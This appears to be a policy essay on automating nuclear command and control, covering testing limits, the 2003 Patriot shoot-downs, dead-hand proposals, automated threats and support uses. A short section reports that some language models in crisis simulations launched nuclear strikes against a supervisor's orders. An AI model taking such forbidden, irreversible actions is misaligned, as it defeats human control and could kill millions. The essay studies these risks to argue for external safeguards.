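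The more often the program faces false alarms, the lower its chance of wrongly launching on each one must be. In 1979 and 1980, the United States had about one serious false alarm every seven months. At that rate, a program that wrongly launched on 1 in 1,000 false alarms would have about a 1 in 600 chance each year of starting a nuclear war by mistake. To keep that chance below 1 in 10 million a year, the program could wrongly launch on no more than about 1 in 17 million false alarms. Testers would need about 50 million trials without a failure to show that it meets this limit.

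Small yearly risks also add up. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in t years is:

P = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)ᵗ

A system with a 1 in 1,000 risk of a mistaken launch each year has about a 3 per cent risk over 30 years. If all nine nuclear-armed states each had such a system, and the systems failed independently, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 30 years would be about 24 per cent. If the risk per system were 1 in 10 million a year, that chance would be about 1 in 37,000.

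### Why simulations and backups don't close the gap

A computer can run millions of simulated crises, but the formula also assumes that these trials resemble the situations the program will really face. This is the larger obstacle, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack and engineers would have to invent those situations. Suppose 1 in 10,000 real alarms is of a kind that no simulation includes, and the program gets half of these wrong. Its failure rate is then at least 1 in 20,000, however many simulations it passes.

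Testers can miss problems caused by even the conditions everybody knows about. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, describes eight American F-22 fighters whose computers shut down at the international date line during their first deployment to the Pacific. The air force nearly lost the aircraft. The testers knew about the date line but had not found out what the software would do there.

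To test the system in simulation, testers also need to know the correct answers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that people can recognise a bad output only if they can check it against the truth. Testers can check whether the program has correctly identified an object as a missile, but if it must decide whether to retaliate after an explosion of unknown origin, they can only compare its answer with somebody's opinion.

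Testing each component separately doesn't show how the components affect one another. A program with 30 yes-or-no inputs has about a billion possible combinations, which a computer trying 1,000 a second would finish in 12 days. With 60 inputs, it would need about 37 million years. Mistakes in the code are also hard to eliminate. According to Scharre, rigorous testing has in some cases reduced coding errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at that rate it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Many would be harmless, but testers can't know in advance which ones.

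Backups can also fail together from a shared cause. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 alarms, and the second also fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, both will fail about once in 10,000 alarms, rather than once in a million as they would if their failures were independent. Scharre adds that a software flaw in one weapon probably exists in every other weapon of the same type. A fault in a shared launch program could therefore affect a whole missile force at once.

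Software also changes after testing. Engineers install security patches, connect new sensors and retrain models, and any of these could alter how a program responds to an alarm. They could repeat the old tests after each update, but a program adjusted until it passes those tests may do worse in situations they don't cover.

Finally, an enemy could make the system fail more often than random trials suggest. An input that confuses a program might occur by chance only once in a billion times, but someone who discovers it can use it on purpose. In a study that Scharre cites, image-recognition networks identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, in pictures that looked like static to people. A hostile state would have good reason to look for inputs that fool a launch program in the same way, perhaps to stop it from retaliating or to make it attack another country.

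### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system shows that a well-tested automated weapon can fail in war. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three aircrew. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated Patriot's performance in the war.

Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. It met the "always" requirement but not the "never" requirement.

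The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began to descend, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributing causes:

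- Programmers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was not responding, probably because of a power failure that gave the crew no warning. Ground crew had checked it before the flight.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
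- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about other aircraft in the area.
- Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms.

The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

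Commanders then added a safeguard: batteries stayed in automatic mode, but their launchers were kept on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this arrangement contributed to the loss of the F-18. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode and would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. A battery fired at the false track, and the interceptor hit the F-18 while searching for the missile.

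Even a large test would probably not have revealed this problem. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriot shot down roughly 1 in 20,000. If testers had sent 1,000 friendly aircraft past Patriot batteries in the same conditions, there would have been about a 95 per cent chance of no shoot-down. The Defense Science Board similarly points out that 60 batteries watching that many flights made possibly millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could cause a death.

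There had been warnings. The board writes that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, reports that the same kind of incident had occurred in operational tests after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 he had warned the army about its reliance on automatic mode. So tests can miss a rare fault, and even when they reveal one, the organisation may ignore it.

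One of the engineers at Patriot's manufacturer told Hawley that they had adapted the system's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Safeguard's designers expected it to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where there would be little else to hit. The logic was reasonable there, but Patriot used it among thousands of friendly aircraft, with deadly results. A nuclear launch system could have a similar problem, because it would be designed for war but spend nearly all its time in peacetime.

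The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley agrees that Patriot crews trusted the system too much, but he doubts that supervision would fix this. People struggle to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, and then to understand a situation well enough to intervene within a minute. In his experience, officials have been willing to say that a weapon is under human control when somebody is merely sitting at the console.

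### Software that doesn't keep to its orders

Patriot's computer followed its rules, and the trouble came from the rules and the people using them. Language models may also violate their instructions, as some did in the crisis games when they launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. This is a reason not to rely on written instructions to prevent forbidden actions. If a model obeyed a ban in 1,000 realistic trials, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that it would break the ban less than about once in 330 times. A safer design would block forbidden actions from outside the model, using hardware or simple code that the model could not change.

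### Proofs, reviews and risk limits

Engineers can check a small program more thoroughly with formal verification than with trials. They prove mathematically that the program meets its specification for every possible input. For example, they might prove that a module never passes on a launch command unless it has received two valid codes.

The first difficulty is the size of the software. NASA had teams of engineers check the space shuttle's code, another very laborious method, and eliminated all known errors. But the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines of code, and Scharre considers the process unworkable for programs with many millions. A large neural network is harder still to check because it has no full specification to compare it against.

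A proof also shows only that a program does what its specification requires. A computer that provably followed the simple retaliation rule could still attack a country that had done nothing. It may be most useful to prove that a program cannot launch anything unless a human enters a code. Such a proof would make a decision aid safer, but a system that needs a human's code is not an autonomous nuclear weapon.

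Governments can also commission fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for new reviews that take account of AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The essay warns that these assumptions "may no longer be valid".

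Reviewers can find a missing check, or two backups that depend on the same circuit, without running millions of trials. But a review cannot produce a reliable failure rate, and it helps only if someone acts on it, as Patriot showed. Its quality also depends on who does it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* adds that researchers have paid more attention to how AI might upset the balance between nuclear powers than to the weaknesses of AI systems themselves.

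In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) suggest that states could agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year, whatever mixture of people and software they use. The idea comes from civil nuclear power, where American regulators set a goal in 1986 of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan think a promise to keep a human in the loop gives a false sense of security.

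Analysts would estimate the risk by drawing an event tree, which starts with an error and follows it through each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan use the example of an AI that invents a threat. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Step | If the officers have separate data | If they rely on the same data as the backup |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reports a threat that does not exist | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
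| The backup system fails to correct it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| The officers fail to notice | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| The leader orders a strike | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Risk of accidental launch per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The first arrangement exceeds the proposed limit by a factor of ten and the second by a factor of 500. A government that drew this tree would learn, even from rough numbers, that separate data for the officers matter a great deal.

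An event tree also makes testing look easier than it is. About 300 trials without a failure would show that officers miss fewer than 1 false report in 100, but each trial would have to use a report that the backup had already failed to correct, and those are probably the most convincing ones. Testers would need about 30,000 ordinary simulation runs to collect 300 such reports. The tree also includes only the errors that somebody has thought of.

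Hellman, who has applied this kind of analysis to nuclear deterrence, also points out that a cooling pump in a power station either works or doesn't, whereas crises vary in severity and people affect the outcome at many points. He still thinks an estimate accurate to within a factor of 10 or 100 is useful. Such an estimate might identify a dangerous design, but it could not show that a system was just inside the limit. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They argue that the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

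### Nobody has measured human reliability either

It would be inconsistent to require millions of tests on software and none on presidents and their officers. The American armed forces screen everyone who works with nuclear weapons by checking their background, health and qualifications and interviewing them, and they repeat the evaluation periodically. This screening can remove people who seem unfit, but it doesn't show how often those who remain would misjudge a warning.

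The United States regularly tests its nuclear command system, for instance by simulating missile launches twice a year. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of the American instruction for these tests, notes that the performance figures are classified and finds that the overall probability of "positive control", roughly the ability to have a nuclear order carried out, is unknown. The Nautilus Institute also warns that the methods may overstate how well the system would work in wartime, which might make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. A simulated launch can test whether an order would get through, but not whether a president would give the order by mistake.

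History provides only limited evidence. Missile-warning radars have operated since 1960, and no false alarm has led to a launch. If each of those 66 years counts as one trial, the same formula as before rules out only a yearly risk above about 4 per cent. The true risk may be far lower, but 66 years without such a launch are not enough to show it.

The reliability of both human control and autonomous systems is therefore unknown. This weakens any claim that people are safe, but it does not support replacing them, because a government would be swapping one unknown risk for another. People are also less likely to all make the same mistake than several copies of one program are, although officers share procedures and training, so their mistakes are not fully independent.

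Scharre also values a human in the loop because a person who doesn't prevent a faulty weapon's first mistake can still stop it before it makes a second. This argument is strong for a drone that attacks one vehicle at a time. For nuclear missiles, it applies only before launch, because nobody can recall them and the first mistake could start a war.

Armed forces could at least compare people and software by giving both the same simulated alarms. If officers wrongly accepted 5 per cent of false alarms and a program accepted 1 per cent, testing each on about 300 false alarms would usually reveal the difference. The result would apply only to the kinds of alarm in the simulation, and it could not show that either was reliable enough to be trusted with a launch.

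## Which purposes an autonomous system can serve

How reliable an autonomous system must be depends on what a government wants it to do. A program that predicts when a missile's battery will fail can be wrong fairly often without hurting anyone, but a single mistake by a program that launches the missile could start a war. Supporters of automation have proposed it for guaranteeing retaliation, making threats more convincing and getting warheads past defences. They have also proposed it for support work that leaves nuclear decisions to people, and their case for that is much stronger.

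### Guaranteeing retaliation

A country is less likely to launch a nuclear attack if it expects its victim to hit back. It might hope to escape retaliation by killing the victim's leaders, or cutting their communications, before they can give an order. Automated retaliation would remove that hope, but only if the software could recognise a nuclear attack, establish who launched it and get an order through to the surviving weapons. If a false alarm triggered a launch, nobody could call the missiles back, and millions of people could die.

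In the best-known proposal for an American system, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new weapons leave a president too little time to respond, a problem they called attack-time compression. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and by roundabout routes, so radars may not detect them in time.

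Artificial intelligence was the last of four solutions that Lowther and McGiffin offered. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by moving its land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to strike first if intelligence showed that an attack was coming. It could also station missiles close to its rivals, which would then have equally little time to respond and might agree to arms control. Or the president could choose responses in advance and leave software to detect an attack, select one of them and order it. Lowther and McGiffin did not insist on this last option, and they admitted that artificial intelligence often fails. Their main complaint was that existing plans to modernise the nuclear forces ignored the loss of time.

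About five years later, they made a firmer and more detailed proposal in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warning data and show the president which chosen response best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would find the closest match and authorise the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary that it was on. Several differently designed algorithms would perform each task, and a person would step in if their results differed.

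The manual mode has attractions. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision for the first time with less than ten minutes to make it. Thinking through the options beforehand would probably help and doesn't require automatic launch.

In automatic mode, the software in Lowther and McGiffin's design would determine whether an attack had come and which of the planned scenarios it resembled, so the system would be an autonomous nuclear weapon as defined here. Lowther and McGiffin say the design gives artificial intelligence no authority to decide because the president has already decided, but the president would have decided only what to do if an attack came. The closest scenario might also be a poor fit. For example, if a rogue officer fired one missile, the software might trigger the response that the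 president had chosen for a deliberate attack. Using several algorithms would not help if all of them received the same false data, as could have happened when test data reached the warning screens in 1979.

Another weakness of the American system is that, in automatic mode, it would respond to weapons still in flight. Lowther and McGiffin think the Soviet Union built Perimeter partly so that its leaders could wait out a possible attack without losing the ability to retaliate. This is probably the best argument for a dead hand, because leaders who trust it have less reason to launch on a warning that may be false. Perimeter allowed leaders to wait because, by most accounts, it required evidence of nuclear explosions. Responding before any explosion would bring back the danger of launching on a false alarm.

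#### Whether submarines already do the job

O'Brien (2019) disputes in *Whither Skynet?* that the United States has lost much warning time. He writes that a hypersonic glider is slower over long distances than an ordinary intercontinental missile and therefore gives more warning. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades.

O'Brien also points out that some American missile submarines are always at sea, so an attacker who destroyed Washington and every silo and airfield would still face retaliation. In case the government is lost, he suggests giving each submarine a "letter of last resort", as Britain does, with sealed instructions for the commander. He would also rely on mobile command posts and give the president's aircraft the ability to refuel in flight.

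In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) replied that he was worried about communications as well as weapons. An attack might destroy both the peacetime network and the smaller one the armed forces designed to survive it. This concern is serious, but a letter already aboard a submarine doesn't depend on either network. The commander would still have to establish, with limited information, that the government was gone, but could take days to do so.

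Speed matters less for retaliation than Lowther and McGiffin suggest. A retaliatory launch can't stop warheads already on their way, although it might destroy some that the enemy has kept back. Retaliation is useful mainly because the threat of it deters an attack. An attacker who expects to lose its cities next week has almost as much reason not to attack as one who expects to lose them within the hour.

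The submarine argument would be weaker if an enemy could find the submarines. Horowitz and colleagues think that uncrewed vehicles might one day follow them, and that machine learning could help locate mobile missiles on land. Some nuclear-armed states also lack a secure submarine force. But software can launch only the weapons that survive an attack, so a state without secure submarines would have to either launch on warning or hide its missiles better. Hiding them better would solve the problem without the risk of launching on a false alarm.

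O'Brien also objects that an enemy would feed a launch system false data before a war and attack its sensors once the war began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that became the world's best player of the board game Go, but O'Brien replies that a Go program always receives the correct position of every piece. Lowther answers that layers of protection have prevented nuclear mistakes despite human failings, and that artificial intelligence would need such layers too. However, several of those layers consisted of people comparing separate sources of data, and automatic mode would remove the last person who could refuse to launch.

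### A break-even calculation

A dead hand could still be worthwhile if it prevented more wars than it started. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country faces a 0.10 per cent risk of nuclear attack each year and that automation would cut this to 0.08 per cent. Suppose also that an accidental launch would do the same amount of harm as an attack. Automation then reduces the expected harm only if

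yearly risk of an accidental launch < 0.10% − 0.08% = 0.02%

In other words, the system must cause fewer than 1 accidental launch in 5,000 years.

The result depends heavily on how many attacks the system would deter. If submarines already deter almost everyone who can be deterred, automation might reduce the risk only to 0.099 per cent, and the limit would tighten to 1 accidental launch in 100,000 years. It would also tighten if an accident did more harm than an attack:

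limit = reduction in the yearly risk of attack × harm from an attack ÷ harm from an accident

A rival might build a similar system in response. If the two systems were equally prone to accidents, each would have to cause fewer than 1 accidental launch in 10,000 years, even if the rival's system did not weaken the original country's deterrent.

If serious false alarms continued at the rate of 1979 and 1980, about 8,600 would occur in 5,000 years, and the software would be allowed to launch in response to no more than one of them. By the 3 ÷ p rule for testing, it would have to handle about 26,000 realistic false alarms without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that it met this limit.

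The benefit would be even harder to demonstrate. In the example, automation reduces the frequency of attacks from one in 1,000 years to one in 1,250, and no historical record is long enough to reveal such a change. A government could at least study false alarms to estimate the danger, but it would have to guess how many attacks automation had prevented.

### Making threats more convincing

A threat to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons is fairly believable. A threat to use them over something smaller is less believable when the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out could be suicidal. Political scientists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window gains an advantage, because now only the other driver can prevent a crash.

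An automated launch system could serve the same purpose. An essay in War on the Rocks describes a "little black box" imagined by Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear bargaining. He reasoned that the more automatic a country's response is, the less an enemy gains by testing whether the country's leaders mean what they say.

#### The experiment on MPs and the public

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. They asked British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs) to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

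In one version, Putin still decides whether to launch. In the other, Russia's artificial intelligence will launch automatically if its warning systems detect the NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm the threat in both versions, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, and said whether Britain should take part anyway.

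Each person in the two public surveys saw only one of these versions. The first survey included a sentence stating that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it from the second survey because a real system might include an override. There were too few MPs to divide into groups, so each MP saw both versions in random order, with the second survey's milder wording.

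| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Was the automated threat more believable? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Did it make people more willing to back down? | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did people think an accidental launch was more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

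In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary one. Support for crossing it was still between 42 and 47 per cent. Automation did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia, or their views on military spending and nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to turn people against Russia in ways that would later harm Moscow, but found no clear sign of this.

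In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a later article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automation made the public over 13 points more likely to believe the threat, and they call the effects "meaningful but modest". The paper's first survey found an increase of 12.3 points. The article's figure probably comes from the second survey, since the article refers to more than 1,000 citizens.

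The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and preferred not to take the risk. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters when the threat was so unusual. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. The nine-point difference also amounts to only about ten people in a sample of 117.

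Stating a threat clearly may matter more than automating it. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), reports that MPs found explicit threats significantly more credible and effective than an ambiguous one, whether or not they involved automation.

The scenario was hypothetical and covered one country and one crisis. In it, participants were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. In a real crisis, the threatening country would have to persuade its opponent of this, which is a large obstacle.

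#### The paradox and the bluff

An automated threat gains its force by removing people's chance to reconsider, and that chance is why every known false alarm ended safely. The danger would be particularly great in the Estonian scenario, where the trigger is a conventional attack, because a system that responded to conventional aircraft would probably face far more false alarms than one that responded only to a nuclear attack. NATO's strike aircraft fly training missions near Russia's borders, and a radar could mistake something harmless for one of them, much as the Patriot battery misidentified the British Tornado in 2003.

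The threatening country would therefore be tempted to bluff. Its safest option would be to announce an automatic system while secretly keeping a human in the loop. Its opponent could hardly check this, because no state would reveal the software and risk exposing its weaknesses.

A bluff might work even against a sceptical opponent. Suppose, for illustration, that the opponent sees a 10 per cent chance that a human leader would carry out the threat and a 90 per cent chance that an automatic system would. If it thinks there is only a 25 per cent chance that the automatic system exists, its overall estimate is:

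0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

The announcement has tripled the perceived risk, although the opponent thinks the claim is probably false. The opponent might then act on that belief and discover that the system was real. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a leader caught bluffing would find it harder to make such a threat again.

Analysts disagree about whether any leader would give up control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that elected leaders would face a public outcry and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to hand over important decisions. But Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a ruler who fears a coup might prefer automated forces that a few trusted people can control. Schwartz and Horowitz think that most leaders would refuse, but that a leader who was losing a conventional war might take the risk. They advise NATO countries to rehearse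 their response to an automated threat and not to build such systems themselves.

### Getting past defences

Russia is developing two uncrewed nuclear weapons that are meant to evade American defences. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Since 2018 Putin has presented both as a response to American missile defence, according to Dawn's *Russia tests nuclear-capable Poseidon super torpedo, Putin says*.

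Burevestnik made its first long-range test flight on 21 October 2025, according to a Russian general quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025). Putin then announced a successful test of Poseidon on 28 October, according to TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025). He claimed that nobody could intercept Poseidon and that Burevestnik had unlimited range. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz still listed nuclear-powered cruise missiles and underwater drones among the weapons Russia was developing.

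Much less is known about how autonomous they are. Cyprus Mail's *Russia tests nuclear capable Poseidon super torpedo, Putin says* (2025) notes that few details about Poseidon are confirmed and describes it as a cross between a torpedo and a drone. Starchak (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, calls it an autonomous underwater vehicle. This is a common term for an uncrewed craft that steers itself, and it doesn't establish that Poseidon can choose a target.

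Russia would gain little by letting Poseidon or Burevestnik choose its own target. Poseidon's advantages are its depth, speed and range, and Burevestnik's are its low flight and unpredictable route. Both would keep these advantages if an officer fixed the target in advance. Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, makes a better case for autonomous navigation, which would let a carrier keep going if an enemy jammed its communications. He adds that long-lasting uncrewed carriers might make a country less afraid of losing its ability to retaliate.

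O'Brien doubts that Poseidon or Burevestnik changes much. Poseidon can threaten ports and coastal cities, but it could not reach an air base in Nebraska and would struggle to get close enough to Washington. Burevestnik would be hard to detect, but so are other cruise missiles, and the United States abandoned its own attempt to build a nuclear-powered one.

#### Calling back a carrier that is out of contact

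An uncrewed carrier must navigate for thousands of kilometres, detonate only at its target and, ideally, obey an order to turn back. A mistake could do enormous damage, since analysts estimate that Poseidon would carry a two-megaton warhead, nearly seven times the yield of the 300-kiloton weapons in the earlier examples. Either weapon could also spread radioactive material from its reactor if it crashed or sank without detonating.

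The long journey makes recall more useful but also more difficult. A torpedo travelling at an assumed 100 kilometres an hour would need more than three days to cover 8,000 kilometres. The two governments could agree a ceasefire in that time, but most radio signals don't travel far through seawater, so a recall order might not reach the torpedo. A bomber crew out of contact can at least consider whether the situation has changed.

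Designers would have to decide what the carrier does when it receives no messages. If it continues, it may destroy a city after the war has ended. If it turns back, an enemy can defeat it by blocking its communications. If it can accept a recall message, an enemy might forge one. Good codes would make forgery much harder but would not help a genuine message reach a torpedo deep underwater. Horowitz and colleagues warn more generally that uncrewed nuclear carriers could be hacked or slip out of control.

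A carrier that selected its own target would add the risk of misidentification. It might arrive when a hospital ship is in the harbour or an evacuation is under way, with no way to get a human decision on whether to proceed. These dangers outweigh any military benefit that Russia or its critics have so far identified in letting the carrier select its target.

### Support work

Most of the useful tasks for software are further from the launch decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers a use less risky if little depends on it, people have time to review the results, and there are clear criteria for judging them. It also helps if private companies are developing similar tools and engineers can isolate the software when it fails.

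Maintenance fits this description well. Software could study fault records and recommend which parts to replace. If it recommends replacing a good battery, a technician loses an afternoon's work, and if it misses a bad one, ordinary inspections may still find it. Engineers can also compare its predictions with the failures that occur.

Communications software that searches for a surviving route is riskier, because an error could delay a president's order. Engineers can test it by cutting links and jamming signals. They can also separate it from the equipment that creates and checks launch codes, since it should be able to relay orders but never create them.

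Software for sorting intelligence could prevent dangerous misunderstandings. O'Brien gives the example of the Soviet ship Aleksandrovsk. In 1962, American intelligence photographed it at a naval base where the Soviet Union stored nuclear warheads, and later in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. In the meantime, American leaders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without this evidence that warheads were there. A program that matched the two photographs could have alerted analysts during the crisis, and they could have checked the match by looking at the pictures.

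#### Forecasting how an enemy will react

Planning aids are harder to judge. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) accepts that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but he wants military planners to have software that predicts an adversary's response. In his hypothetical example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The program predicts a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance that China does nothing, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on the American base in Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii.

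Such a forecast could be useful, since a 12 per cent chance of nuclear war might persuade a commander to choose another target. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use a program that predicts enemy reactions better than people do, but it would be hard to show that a program does. If it put the risk of a Chinese nuclear strike on Hawaii at 2 per cent, then by the 3 ÷ p rule planners would need to observe about 60 similar attacks without such a strike to rule out a true risk of 5 per cent. No such record exists, and exact percentages may make a forecast look better founded than it is. In Payne's crisis games, Gemini wrongly predicted GPT-5.2's behaviour from its earlier restraint, and a program trained on past crises could make the same mistake about China.

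#### When advice misleads

People can lose much of their influence over the final decision even if they still make it. The Arms Control Association's *'Skynet' Revisited* warns that machines may end up assessing the enemy's intentions and narrowing the list of responses before a leader sees the assessment or the options.

Johnson illustrates the danger with a fictional war over Taiwan. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel at 6.30 in the morning. The American advisory program classifies Chinese military movements as a serious threat and recommends a show of force, so the White House sends bombers. The Chinese program classifies the American activity as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first with conventional weapons, and Chinese leaders agree. At 7.55 the American program recommends a limited nuclear strike, and a nuclear exchange follows.

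People approve every attack in this story, and neither side has fully autonomous weapons. Each program treats the other side's reaction as evidence of hostility, although its own advice helped to cause that reaction. The story's leaders are unusually obedient, and because it is fiction, it can't show how likely such a war is. But it identifies a fault that tests of a single program could miss, because the fault arises only when two programs respond to each other. Governments could look for this fault by running their software against a simulated rival that also uses such software.

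Support tools can also cause trouble when they work properly. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) says that artificial intelligence improves strategic warning and targeting but could destabilise deterrence. A program that reliably found hidden missile launchers might frighten an adversary into launching sooner or automating its retaliation.

One use of automation would give people more chances to stop an escalation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes automatic "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. For instance, ordinary code might prevent an advisory program from changing the alert level of nuclear forces. A mistaken block would be much easier to correct than a mistaken launch, because an officer could still give the instruction by another route, with some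 delay.

The table compares these functions. The evidence column gives what a cautious government might reasonably demand, rather than an official standard.

| Function | Cost of an error | Can people undo it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance | A wasted inspection or a missile out of service | Usually | Comparison with real faults |
| Routing messages | A late or lost order | Often, by using another route | Tests with damaged and jammed networks, and proof that the program can't create an order |
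| Filtering warnings | A missed attack, or a false alarm that officers believe | Until a leader acts on it | Trials on past and simulated alarms, with separate sensor data for officers |
| Forecasting enemy reactions | A leader takes a step that provokes a nuclear strike | Only before the leader acts | A record of accurate forecasts in real crises, which are rare |
| Blocking escalation by software | A delay to a legitimate action | Yes, if an officer can override the block in time | Proof that the block works, and practice in overriding it |
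| Carrying a warhead to a target that a person chose | A detonation in the wrong place or after the war has ended | Only if a recall message arrives | Long-distance trials, including loss of contact and forged messages |
| Carrying a warhead to a target that software chose | The destruction of a city or port that nobody meant to attack | Only if a recall message arrives | All of the above, and very low rates of misidentification under deception |
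| Automating a threat against conventional attack | Nuclear war over a stray aircraft or a radar error | No | Almost no errors among large numbers of ordinary flights, and evidence that the threat deters |
| Automating retaliation for a nuclear attack | Nuclear war over a false alarm or against the wrong country | No | In the break-even example, about 26,000 realistic false alarms without a launch, and evidence that the system prevents attacks |

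## What military doctrine says about human control

No treaty among the nuclear-armed states requires a person to decide on the use of a nuclear weapon. The existing rules are national laws, directives, doctrine and political statements, and some bind governments much more firmly than others. A law binds the government until the legislature changes it. A directive is an order from a defence ministry to its own staff, which the ministry can rewrite or waive. Doctrine is written guidance on how forces should fight, and commanders can depart from it when they judge that circumstances require it. In a political statement, a government tells other countries what it intends, but a later government can drop the commitment without breaking any law.

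### American promises about nuclear weapons

In October 2022 the Biden administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The commitment therefore covers the warnings and advice that reach the president beforehand and the handling of the order afterwards, as well as the decision itself.

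Congress then put a narrower principle into law. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual defence policy act, says that artificial intelligence "should not compromise" the requirement for "positive human actions in execution" of a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. A positive action is presumably something a person does, like turning a key, rather than a failure to object. A system that fired unless an officer stopped it would therefore go against the policy.

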